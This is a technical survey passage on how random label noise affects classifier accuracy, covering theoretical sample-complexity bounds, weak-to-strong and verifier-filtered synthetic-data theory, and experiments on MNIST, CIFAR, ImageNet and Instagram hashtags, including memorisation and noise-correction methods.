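A cleverer learner can't avoid the factor in general. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that, with two classes, the number of examples must be at least proportional to

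d/((1 − 2w)²ε),

where w is the wrong-label rate, ε is the error the learner aims for, and d measures how rich its set of possible rules is. Since w = r/2 for clean labels with two classes, 1 − 2w is 1 − r. The theorem holds even for learners that run on a quantum computer.

Angluin and Laird showed that a learner can find the best rule even when the noise rate is unknown. However, it is then impossible to determine how much data is enough. Diochnos notes that learning algorithms often require an upper bound on the rate for this reason, and describes how to estimate one from a separate set of examples when the noise is random.

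### The same factor in general error bounds

The voting model assumes that the learner already knows which inputs are similar. Zhu and colleagues drop this assumption and study a learner that picks, from a set of classifiers, the one with the fewest disagreements with the noisy labels. If the set contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, the learner's expected error exceeds the lowest possible one by at most about

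ε + (1/κ)√(V/n),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here n is the number of examples and V measures the richness of the set of classifiers. The relative signal strength, the fraction of the correct label's lead that survives corruption, is above κ for all but a fraction ε of inputs.

The usual learning rate is √(V/n), and noise divides it by the signal strength. Under uniform replacement of clean labels, ε is zero and κ is 1 − r, so keeping the bound constant requires n to grow as 1/(1 − r)², as in the voting model. At r = 0.9, if two classifiers' true error rates differ by 10 percentage points, their rates of disagreement with the noisy labels differ by only one point. Sampling error in these disagreement rates is still about 1/√n, so detecting the difference takes a hundred times as many examples as with clean labels.

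Zhu and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee an excess error smaller than a constant times 1/(κ√n) across all problems of this kind. The factor of 1/κ therefore remains in the guarantee even for learners that account for the noise. However, such bounds describe the worst case and can be far from a learner's actual accuracy. In the voting example with m = 100 and r = 0.8, a standard bound of the exponential form above limits the error to 28%, but the actual error is 5%.

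The bound is less favourable if corruption weakens some inputs much more than others. Suppose the fraction of inputs with a signal strength below κ is proportional to κ, so some inputs have almost no signal. The guaranteed excess error then shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. The voting model suggests that inputs with a small margin fail at a lower r than inputs with a large one, so accuracy falls more gradually and over a wider range of r on a dataset that mixes them than on either group alone.

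### When labels stop helping

In the settings covered so far, enough extra data could always make up for uniform replacement. When each example has far more measurements than there are examples, computing time also matters. *More Supervision, Less Computation* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studies two equally common classes with d measurements per example, such as the activity of d genes. Each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, and the class averages differ in at most s of the measurements. A coin toss replaces each label with probability 1 − α, so α equals 1 − r.

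Their question is whether a test on n examples can detect that the classes differ at all. They measure the difference as the squared distance between the class averages, relative to the spread within each class. A test can either use the labels or ignore them, and the smallest difference it can detect is, up to a constant factor:

| | Using the labels | Ignoring the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible test | s log d/((1 − r)²n) | √(s log d/n) |
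| Best efficient test | s log d/((1 − r)²n) | s/√n |

A test that uses the labels compares the average of each measurement between the two labelled groups and finds the largest gap. This is quick, and its requirement contains the familiar 1/(1 − r)². A test that ignores the labels checks whether the inputs seem to form two clusters. The best such test tries every set of s measurements, which takes exponential time. Efficient tests examine one measurement at a time but need a larger difference between the classes.

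With n = 10,000, d = 100,000, s = 100 and all the unknown constants set to 1, both the best possible test and efficient tests do better with the labels up to r of about 0.42. In this range, efficient tests do as well as the best possible test. Between about 0.42 and 0.66, the best possible test does better without the labels, but efficient tests still benefit from them. Above 0.66, efficient tests also do better without the labels, and the smallest difference they can detect is about three times the smallest that the best possible test can detect. At r = 0.5, about 5,000 labels are still untouched, but they essentially don't improve the best possible test.

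The positions of these boundaries are only illustrative, because the theorems don't fix the constants. The theorems also assume that the spread and correlations of the measurements are known and that s is much smaller than √d. "Efficient" here refers to algorithms that obtain a limited number of averages over the data and never inspect individual examples. This covers many common methods, including gradient-based training, but not every fast algorithm. In part of the range, the proved limit for efficient tests is lower than the formula in the table by a logarithmic factor.

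Yi and colleagues study whether a difference is detectable, and their results don't give a curve of test accuracy against r. They also extend the argument to estimation, showing that when the difference is too small for an efficient test to detect, no efficient algorithm of this type can estimate it accurately.

Later work has found related gaps for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) reports that the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε if computing time is unlimited, but apparently as 1/ε² for efficient algorithms. Reducing the error tenfold would then take an efficient algorithm a hundred times as many examples, instead of ten times as many. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Ilias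 Diakonikolas, Jelena Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap for inputs with a bell-shaped distribution. The evidence for both gaps, like that of Yi and colleagues, covers only restricted families of algorithms.

### A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies labels produced by another model. A weak teacher learns from n correct labels and then labels m new examples, and a strong student learns from those m labels alone. Both are linear classifiers with more features than training examples. Each fits all its training labels exactly, using the smallest coefficients that do so.

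A small group of features varies more than the rest, and the true label depends on just one feature in this group. The student's version of the data emphasises the group more strongly than the teacher's does. The theorem assumes that the number of features and the number of weak labels, m, grow as powers of n. As n grows, the teacher's accuracy tends to 50%, the level of guessing. The student's accuracy still tends to 100% if m grows faster than a certain power of n, but tends to 50% if m grows more slowly.

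In one of the settings that the theorem covers, the critical power is 1.2. Ignoring constants, a teacher with 1,000 correct labels would have to label about 4,000 examples. The student succeeds because the small amount of true signal in the weak labels accumulates in the feature that matters, while the teacher's errors are spread over many other features. Wu and Sahai express the student's accuracy as

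1/2 + arctan(λ)/π,

where λ is the ratio of surviving signal to contamination from other features. The accuracy is 53% when λ = 0.1, 75% when λ = 1 and 97% when λ = 10.

Unlike in the voting model, the outcome here depends on the number of weak labels, and the share of random labels isn't varied. The errors also aren't random, since the teacher's answer is a fixed function of the input and the student could reproduce every mistake. Wu and Sahai exclude independent random errors, which they regard as an easier problem. Their theorem shows that a learner can sometimes overcome systematic errors, but only when its features already favour the true pattern over the teacher's mistakes.

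More weak labels may not always help. The theorem has an upper limit on m, and Wu and Sahai expect, but haven't proved, that a student trained by gradient descent will imitate its teacher once the weak labels far outnumber the features.

They also ran simulations with n = 50 and up to about 160 weak labels. Where the theorem predicted success, the student's accuracy rose with m but didn't jump from 50% to 100%. At this size, a classifier that averaged the examples with each label did significantly better than one that fitted every label exactly. Averaging is close to taking a vote and approximates the first few steps of gradient descent, so the result gives some support for stopping training early.

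### Generated data and an imperfect verifier

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies training on examples labelled by an AI model, the generator. A verifier, which is a program or model that marks answers right or wrong, first filters these examples. It keeps each correctly labelled example with probability φ and each wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. A linear classifier then learns from the examples that remain.

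If the generator's wrong-label rate is w, a fraction (1 − w)φ of all the examples are correct and kept, while a fraction wψ are wrong and kept. The correct ones are in the majority when

w < φ/(φ + ψ).

The theorem shows that, with two equally common classes and unlimited data, this majority alone determines whether the classifier is right. The classifier agrees with the best possible one on every input below the threshold and gives the opposite answer on every input above it, so its accuracy, measured as agreement with the best possible classifier, drops from 100% to 0%.

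Without selection, φ equals ψ and the threshold is 50%. With a perfect verifier, ψ is zero and the threshold is 100%. With φ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.3, the threshold is about 73%. In that case, 53% of the kept examples are correct at w = 0.70, and 47% are correct at w = 0.75.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A verifier that keeps all the correct examples and 10% of the wrong ones has the same 91% threshold as one that keeps 10% of the correct examples and 1% of the wrong ones. The two are equally good with unlimited data, but the stricter one is worse when data is limited, because it keeps only a tenth as many examples in the same mix of correct and wrong labels.

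The proof assumes that inputs have so many dimensions that any two examples of a class are about equally similar. In effect, each class is a single kind of input, and the prediction for it depends on the labels of all its examples combined. The proof also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently, with the same error rates throughout a class. In real data some examples are harder than others, so the generator and the verifier may fail on the same ones.

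Feng and colleagues ran simulations in which the verifier was a slightly wrong linear classifier, so its mistakes depended on the input. With the less accurate of two such verifiers, about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than a larger number. This fits the idea that extra data first average out random variation and then reinforce the verifier's mistakes.

The paper also reports an experiment with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. The generator had learned from 200,000 correct examples. A new model trained on 10 million of its unselected answers did worse than the generator. When a verifier selected the answers, performance improved as the verifier became more accurate, and the new model overtook the generator once the threshold φ/(φ + ψ) reached about 0.65. The paper describes this value as close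 to the generator's error rate and as a sign of the predicted transition. However, its table gives the generator an accuracy of about 20% on this measure, so the error rate is about 80%. The theorem also assumes two classes, while an eigenvalue problem has many possible wrong answers. The experiment supports the ranking of verifiers better than it supports the position of the threshold.

### Jumps in the limit and steep curves at finite size

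These theorems all describe a change that becomes sharp as something grows without bound, but the quantity that has to cross the boundary differs.

| Model | What varies | What happens in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Voting model | Replaced share r | Accuracy is 100% for every r below 1 and 50% at r = 1 |
| Feng and colleagues | Generator's wrong-label rate | Accuracy jumps from 100% to 0% at φ/(φ + ψ) |
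| Wu and Sahai | Number of weak labels, as a power of n | Accuracy jumps from 50% to 100% |
| Yi and colleagues | Difference between the classes | Detection changes from guesswork to reliable |

In the voting model and the model of Feng and colleagues, accuracy drops discontinuously as the labels get worse. Wu and Sahai's transition is also discontinuous, but on a compressed scale that expresses m as a power of n. When n is very large, a tenfold increase in m hardly changes that power, so accuracy could rise gradually over a tenfold range of m and still appear as a jump in the theorem. Yi and colleagues locate their boundary, which depends on r, only up to a constant factor. Their phase transition is in what a test can detect, and it doesn't predict a sudden drop in accuracy at some value of r.

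At finite size, accuracy need not jump in any of these models as labels get worse. In the voting example, the curve is smooth throughout and steepest just before r = 1, where each additional percentage point of replacement lowers accuracy by about 3 points with m = 100 and about 32 points with m = 10,000.

El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, show the same smoothing in a model closely related to Feng and colleagues'. They let the number of dimensions grow in proportion to the number of examples, so the number of examples per dimension stays limited. The threshold is still φ/(φ + ψ), where accuracy is 50%, but accuracy now changes gradually around that point. The jump returns only when the number of examples per dimension goes to infinity.

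Their formula is simplest without a verifier and with a very strong penalty on large coefficients, which makes the classifier average the examples with each label. If the labels start clean and the class averages are each one standard deviation from the midpoint between them, accuracy is

Φ(1/√(1 + 1/(c(1 − r)²))),

where c is the number of examples per dimension and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The data and the corruption enter only through c(1 − r)², so this model follows the same rule as the vote. The classes overlap, and even the best classifier reaches only 84%.

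| Replaced share (r) | 1 example per dimension | 100 per dimension | 10,000 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 81% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 76% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 54% | 76% |

With one example per dimension, accuracy declines from the start, whereas with 10,000 it barely changes up to r = 0.9 and then drops quickly. The classifier and the type of noise are the same in both cases, so the shape of a single accuracy curve can't establish whether a learner has a phase transition.

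Repeating the experiment with different amounts of data is more informative. If the voting model is right, quadrupling the data should halve both the width of the fall and the distance from its start to r = 1. If the fall stops narrowing as data grow, different inputs may be losing their correct labels at different values of r, as happens when replacement labels follow unequal label frequencies.

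## Experiments on image classifiers trained with random labels

Theory predicts that, with enough data, accuracy stays almost flat as random labels replace correct ones and then falls steeply. Some image classifiers follow this pattern, but others trained on the same photographs lose accuracy steadily from the first few per cent of random labels. The outcome depends largely on how long training continues and how much of the network learns from the noisy labels.

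### Diluting clean labels with random ones

Much of the interest in the plateau dates from 2017, when Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones and trained standard networks on the mixture, without any special handling of label noise. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean one (a) | Network | Test accuracy | Replacement with equal evidence |
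|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | Convolutional, 4 layers | 91% | r = 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Residual, 101 layers | 85% | r = 0.70 |
| ImageNet | 5 | Residual, 18 layers | 70% (top five guesses) | r = 0.59 |

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across an image, and a residual network is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. An answer on ImageNet counts as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

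The last column gives the equivalent fraction of labels replaced in a fixed dataset for each dilution. By the data rule, adding *a* random labels per clean label leaves as much evidence as replacing a fraction 1 − 1/√(1 + *a*) of the original labels. The MNIST result is therefore comparable to replacing 90% of the labels.

The type of network strongly affected how well it tolerated random labels. With 100 random labels per clean one on MNIST, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only about 40% accuracy. Networks with one to four hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly as the share of random labels rose, and the convolutional network lost it most slowly. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer network also tolerated random labels better than convolutional networks with four or six layers. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that larger networks tend to be more robust.

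However, these networks differ in design as well as size, and design can matter even without noise. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with clean labels, a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters reached 52% accuracy, while a convolutional one with 1.4 million reached 76%. A convolutional network recognises the same shape in different positions, so it may pool evidence from more examples, which means a larger m in the voting model.

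Two details affect how to interpret the dilution experiments. For each noise level, Rolnick and colleagues trained models with several learning rates (the size of each training step) and kept the best result. They also reused images. At a = 100, the same MNIST digit appeared once with its correct label and about 100 times with random ones. A network outputs one prediction per image, so it can't memorise all these conflicting labels.

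One experiment tested whether reusing the same images for clean and noisy labels affected the results. It used 2,500 clean labels and drew the noisy examples either from the same images or from the rest of MNIST. The results were almost identical. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the version without reuse can't go beyond about 23 random labels per clean one. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether fresh images would give the same results at 100 random labels per clean one (a = 100).

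Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favour particular classes. They fixed a at 20 and gradually made one wrong label more common for each class, until it was as frequent as the correct one. Depending on the run, the favoured label was one that networks often confuse with the correct class, one they rarely confuse with it, or a random one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two labels were almost equally common, as the theory of the most common label predicts. Favouring random classes reduced accuracy slightly more than favouring confusable ones. In all these runs the error depended only on the digit's class, so a badly written 4 was no more likely to be mislabelled than a neat one.

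Randomly labelled examples reduced accuracy less when their images came from outside the dataset. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the added examples were photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, and each photograph had a random CIFAR-10 label. Accuracy dropped about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding images of static with random labels had no noticeable effect. A network can easily tell static from photographs, so the wrong labels on static don't interfere with learning the correct labels on photographs.

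### How much clean data a network needs

Rolnick and colleagues varied the dataset size and found a critical amount of clean data at each noise level. On MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy at a noise level of a = 10, and about 10,000 at a = 50. Accuracy levelled off soon after this point, and with enough data the networks reached similar accuracy at every noise level tested. An 18-layer residual network on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

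These figures are close to what the 1/(1 − r)² rule predicts. Dilution divides the evidence from a given amount of clean data by 1 + a, so the clean data a network needs should grow in proportion to 1 + a. Going from a = 10 to a = 50 should therefore multiply the requirement by 51/11, or about 4.6, to 9,300 clean labels, compared with the observed 10,000. The whole dataset grows from 22,000 labels to 510,000 because the number of random labels also increases.

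Rolnick and colleagues report that the requirement grows slightly faster than linearly with a, and their result at a = 100 suggests that the departure from linear growth may increase. At that level, the rule predicts that 18,000 to 20,000 clean labels are enough for 90% accuracy. MNIST has three times as many, yet the best network only just passed 90%. The two experiments may have used somewhat different networks, and training may also become harder when clean labels are this diluted.

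### Cancelling errors within a batch

Networks learn in small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to calculate a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to reduce its loss. At a = 100, a batch of 128 examples contains on average only one or two of the original clean examples. Rolnick and colleagues propose that learning still works because random labels push the parameters in many directions and their effects roughly cancel out, while the slightly more numerous correct labels push in a consistent direction. This cancellation in effect reduces the batch size.

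A small convolutional network on MNIST tolerated more label noise as the batch size grew from 32 to 256, which supports the idea that errors from random labels can cancel when averaged over a larger batch. The best learning rate also fell as noise increased. Smaller steps have a similar averaging effect, because the errors of many successive batches can cancel before the weights change much.

They also simulated an infinitely large batch. For an image with output probabilities p_k over K classes, they trained on the expected loss

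−[1/(1 + a)] log p_correct − [a/(K(1 + a))] Σ log p_k.

The first term decreases as the correct class gets more probability, and the second is smallest when all classes have equal probability. Together they are lowest when the outputs equal the true frequencies of the noisy labels, so the correct class still gets the highest probability. With this loss, accuracy didn't fall as *a* increased.

Besides removing the randomness of batches, the simulation supplies the exact label frequencies for every image, which in practice would take an unlimited number of labels per image. It therefore confirms the theory for unlimited data, but can't show that larger batches alone would rescue a network trained on a limited set of noisy labels.

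### Networks that memorise random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that several kinds of network can memorise completely random CIFAR-10 labels. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. The researchers didn't have to adjust the training settings, and training took only moderately longer than with true labels. Common safeguards against overfitting usually did not prevent memorisation, although one network stopped fitting the random labels when training penalised large parameters.

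At r = 1 there is nothing to learn, so this result is compatible with a plateau at lower r. But at intermediate levels their fully trained networks lost accuracy steadily, which conflicts with a plateau. The 2021 textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes this smooth decline as typical of most networks with more parameters than training examples.

A simple calculation explains the shape. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, consider a network that has seen one noisy label for every possible input and copies it. If the inputs are unambiguous, its accuracy is

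1 − w,

where w is the wrong-label rate. In the voting model, this corresponds to m = 1, a vote with a single voter. There is no plateau because no second label can outvote an error. Real test images are new, so the calculation applies only to the extent that a network treats each one like a single training example.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* provides measurements to compare with this formula. A fully connected network with two hidden layers was trained on MNIST for 200 passes through the data, with ten runs at each noise level. Every corrupted label was changed to a wrong one, so the stated noise rate is w.

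| Wrong-label rate (w) | Equivalent r | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy after 200 passes | 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 98.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.22 | 97.3% | 85.5% | 80% |
| 40% | 0.44 | 96.5% | 65.9% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 94.8% | 43.0% | 40% |
| 80% | 0.89 | 86.3% | 20.0% | 20% |

In the same runs, accuracy shows either a plateau or an almost straight decline as w increases, depending on when in training it is measured. The network's peak accuracy fell by less than four points up to w = 60%. By the end of training, the network had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy was close to 1 − w. At the lower noise levels, its final accuracy was a few points above 1 − w, so similar examples still had some influence on its answers.

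The best accuracy also fits the dilution results reasonably well. It was 86% at r = 0.89, while the convolutional network reached 91% at a = 100, which provides the same amount of evidence as r = 0.90. Neither network used all the available signal. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, and a learner that could pool them all into one vote would keep high accuracy until r was about 0.98.

### Which labels a network learns first

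Networks usually learn regular patterns first and individual wrong labels later, a finding that *ChronoSelect* (2025) credits to a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues. Early in training, the correct labels on similar images change the network's weights in the same direction, so the network learns the shared pattern quickly. The size of each change depends on how far the network's output is from the label. Once the network recognises cats, correctly labelled cats barely affect it, while a cat labelled "dog" still produces a large error. The wrong labels then dominate training. Priebe and colleagues quote an earlier study that observed this shift in the gradients.

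In the MNIST runs described above, the network started memorising wrong labels around the tenth to twelfth pass and had memorised half of them by about the twentieth. Test accuracy had peaked several passes earlier. Heavier noise slowed the last stage, with 90% of the wrong labels memorised after about 44 passes at w = 20% and 72 at w = 80%.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) observed the same order in language models that learned to add numbers from examples with some wrong answers. For instance, the training data gave 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473, but the models first learned to produce the correct answer, 5485. Their accuracy on these mislabelled sums was close to 100% after 4,000 training steps, and they began to reproduce the wrong answers only later. By the end they had memorised nearly all the errors but still solved new sums almost perfectly. So memorisation doesn't always damage the general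 rule, although it did in the MNIST runs.

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), however, networks trained on arithmetic with noisy labels fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones during the first passes through the data. Each training step used the whole dataset, and the paper suggests that a wrongly labelled example can then affect the network's weights more than a correctly labelled one. The difference in speed was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Large batches may help errors cancel, as in the dilution experiments, but they don't guarantee that a network will learn the correct pattern first.

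Where the usual order holds, stopping early preserves much of the plateau, but it is hard to choose when to stop without clean labels. In the MNIST study, the researchers identified the best pass using clean test labels, which users of automatic labels generally lack. Waiting until the training loss stopped falling worked poorly, because the loss keeps falling as the network memorises errors. Accuracy at that point, or after all 200 passes, was between 12 and 66 percentage points lower than at the best pass. Held-out noisy labels are a better guide when the noise is uniform, because with enough of them the more accurate of two classifiers also agrees with more labels.

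### Sweeps up to the unlimited-data threshold

To test their theorem, Priebe and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at a range of noise levels. Accuracy declined very slowly until the wrong-label rate approached 90%, the threshold for ten classes. In a second set of runs, every error changed a label to the next class in a fixed order. Each class then had only one possible wrong label, and accuracy dropped at a wrong-label rate of 50%. The researchers didn't force the networks to meet the theorem's consistency condition, which may therefore be stricter than necessary in practice.

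The CIFAR-10 curve contrasts with the steady decline that Zhang and colleagues found on the same photographs. Both experiments used uniform noise, so it can't explain the difference on its own. The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues kept training until their networks had fitted every label.

Zhu and colleagues found turning points at the same two levels. For two classes, they trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on points from overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and accuracy turned downwards when 50% of the labels were wrong. For a two-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, accuracy turned downwards at 90%. Both tasks are easy for their models, which helps to explain why accuracy didn't fall until so close to the limit.

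Flipping labels also makes such a fall look more dramatic, because beyond the threshold a successful learner scores below chance. In the MNIST runs in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, test accuracy was 0.5% when every label was flipped to a wrong class and 10.1% when every label was replaced with a random draw from all ten classes. The flipped labels still carry information, because each one rules out a class.

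In more recent measurements on harder images, accuracy falls as label noise rises, but by less than it would if the network memorised every label. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), a nine-layer convolutional network scored 89.2% on CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise and 81.8% with 50%. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 63.7% and 56.1%. The CIFAR-10 score dropped about seven points between the two noise levels, whereas a network that copied every label would have lost roughly 30.

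The choice of model also matters for text. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) corrupted the labels of 2,818 short texts and compared a neural encoder with a classifier based on word counts. At 20% uniform noise, the encoder lost 3.4 points and the word-count classifier lost 6.9. At 40%, the losses were 8.7 and 19.5 points. The encoder was run only once per noise level, so small differences between its figures mean little.

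### Classifiers on pretrained features

Noisy labels can do less damage if they train only a small part of the system. Zhu and colleagues used frozen, pretrained networks to turn each CIFAR photograph into a list of numbers, called features, then trained only a linear classifier on the noisy labels. One set of features came from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. Two more came from 50-layer residual networks, one trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and the other on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images.

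With all three, accuracy stayed nearly flat as uniform noise increased. A linear classifier on raw pixels was also stable, but its accuracy was low. A 50-layer residual network trained from start to finish on the noisy labels was accurate at low noise but declined as noise increased. Better features therefore raised accuracy at every noise level, while the simple classifier kept it stable.

A linear classifier with 768 features and ten classes has 7,690 parameters, too few to memorise 50,000 random labels. It can only fit patterns that many examples share. Because the features are frozen, label noise can't distort them.

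Freezing the features doesn't always produce a flat curve. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) also used a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features, but with 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

| Labels flipped uniformly | Linear classifier | Two-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.2% | 68.4% |
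| 10% | 52.3% | 58.3% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 53.9% |
| 30% | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| 40% | 40.9% | 45.4% |

The first 10% of label errors lowered each classifier's accuracy by about ten points, even though training stopped early. The classes are probably hard to separate in these features, since the linear classifier reached only 62% accuracy with clean labels. In the voting model, inputs with a small margin are the first to be misclassified as label errors increase.

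The classes are also very unequal in size, and the rarest has 239 photographs. After 40% of all labels flip, about 143 of these keep their correct label, while about 1,430 photographs from other classes receive it, so roughly ten out of eleven labels for the rare class are wrong. The correct label is still the most common one among the rare photographs, but a classifier can use this only if its features separate those photographs cleanly from the rest. Balanced accuracy shows the damage because it gives this class as much weight as the largest.

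Better pretraining doesn't necessarily make a network more tolerant of label noise either. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of pretraining networks that then learned to read chest X-rays. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, gave the best results for adults at higher image resolution. After tests with up to 40% synthetic label noise, they warned against interpreting this advantage simply as better noise resistance.

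### Selecting and correcting noisy labels

Many training methods try to separate correct labels from incorrect ones by the order in which a network learns them. If a network fits correct labels first, examples with a small loss early in training are probably labeled correctly. Co-Teaching, for example, trains two networks, each of which selects small-loss examples for the other to train on.

Li and Wang argue that this approach fails on frozen features, where the losses of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. Their results for uniform noise are less negative. When 40% of all labels were wrong, 95% of the labels were correct among the 39% of examples with the smallest loss. Co-Teaching reached 50.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 45.4% for standard training.

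Co-Teaching failed when 40% of the labels were changed to similar-looking diagnoses. It never recognised three of the rarer classes, although its overall accuracy was 68%. A plausible reason is that rare examples tend to have large losses even when their labels are correct, so the method discards them along with the mislabelled ones.

Some robust methods also reduce accuracy on clean data. ELR, which discourages a network from departing from its early predictions, scored 63.4% on the clean skin-lesion labels and 55.6% with 40% uniform noise. Standard training scored five points higher than ELR on the clean labels and ten points lower with the noise, so ELR's smaller drop is partly due to its lower starting accuracy.

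Another approach, forward correction, uses the known probability that an image of each class receives each label. The network predicts a probability for each true class. The method uses these noise rates to convert the predictions into probabilities for the noisy labels, then trains the network so that they match the labels in the data. With unlimited data, this recovers the true class probabilities. Researchers often attribute poor results in practice to inaccurate estimates of the noise rates.

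Feng, Zhi and colleagues tested this explanation by supplying the exact rates. Accuracy on the CIFAR datasets still peaked early and then collapsed. After long training, it was no better than without correction.

Their analysis explains both stages. Suppose half the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, and a network gives 90% probability to "cat" for a cat photograph labelled "dog", with the rest spread evenly. Standard training pushes the score for "dog" up with a strength of 0.99. Given the network's current probabilities, the label is very likely wrong, so forward correction reduces this strength to about 0.08, which greatly slows memorisation.

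But the corrected loss still pushes the network to fit wrong labels. For one photograph with one label, the loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the class most likely to produce that label, which under uniform noise below the threshold is the label itself. A sufficiently flexible network that trains for long enough therefore copies the wrong labels, just as it would without correction, and its accuracy again approaches 1 − w. It also becomes completely confident in every answer, so its confidence can't be used to detect the errors.

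The remedy that Feng, Zhi and colleagues propose is to restrict what the network can memorise. One version uses a frozen pretrained network and a linear classifier, together with forward correction and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.8% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 42.7% |
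| Forward correction | 86.8% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| DivideMix | 96.1% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 76.0% |
| Frozen features with correction and mixup | 88.1% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 82.5% |

The stated noise levels must refer to the share of labels replaced at random, not the share that are wrong, since there would be nothing to learn if 90% of labels were wrong. Forward correction alone made almost no difference. DivideMix, which treats suspicious examples as unlabelled, was the most accurate method up to r = 0.8, but its accuracy then fell by 17 points. The frozen version lost fewer than six points over the whole range, but was eight points less accurate than DivideMix at low noise. On a real set of web-labelled clothing photographs, the frozen version reached 61.9% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for standard training.

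Even with standard training, accuracy was 62.9% at r = 0.8, whereas a network that had memorised every label would get about 28%. The networks in the table therefore can't have memorised all their labels, and longer training could make accuracy fall much more steeply.

Correction also became steadily more accurate when Feng, Zhi and colleagues increased the number of noisy labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten, approaching the accuracy of an ideal selection method with perfect information about which labels were correct. With ten labels on the same image, correct labels can outvote errors.

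*Noisy Ostracods* (2024), a study of mislabelled images of small crustaceans, found that correction performed poorly even with noise rates calculated from manually checked labels. The paper suggests that the labelling errors depended on more than the class. That may be right, but exact rates didn't prevent collapse under uniform noise either, so the failure alone can't show that the noise model was wrong.

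## Experiments that add random errors to labels made by machines

Automatic labels already contain an unknown number of errors before an experimenter adds more, unlike the mostly correct labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. In theory, a model trained on enough data should keep its accuracy even as many uniform random errors are added, but it should also keep reproducing the mistakes in the original labels. Few experiments test this directly, and most of them stop adding errors before accuracy is likely to collapse.

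### Hashtags on a billion photographs

Mahajan and colleagues ran the largest test. They trained a network with 193 million parameters on about a billion Instagram images labelled with 17,000 hashtags, about two per image. In some runs, they first replaced a share of the hashtags with others, drawn according to how common each was. They then froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its features, using ImageNet's own labels, because retraining the whole network might have hidden the damage.

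Replacing 10% of the hashtags lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two points. A later review, *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), reports a loss of 7.31% to 14.29% at 50%, the highest level tested, depending on the number of ImageNet classes. It doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative losses. Either way, accuracy falls only slightly up to 25% and more steeply after that, and the test didn't include enough corruption to find a collapse.

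Mahajan and colleagues also found that multiplying the number of images by a given factor raised accuracy by a roughly fixed amount, so we can check whether the noise had the same effect as shrinking the dataset. By the data rule, replacing 10%, 25% and 50% of the labels leaves 81%, 56% and 25% of the evidence. A loss of two points at 25% noise would then imply a loss of 0.7 points at 10% and about five at 50%. The reported loss at 10% fits this prediction, but the loss at 50% is larger than predicted.

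Unequal hashtag frequencies may explain part of the difference. The most common hashtag, #fineart, appears over a million times as often as the rarest, #shirtfront, so most false hashtags are common ones, while rare hashtags have few examples to lose. But the true hashtag probably stayed more common than any single false one. Even if the most common hashtag made up a tenth of all replacements, the original hashtag would remain the most common among consistently tagged photographs until r reached about 0.91.

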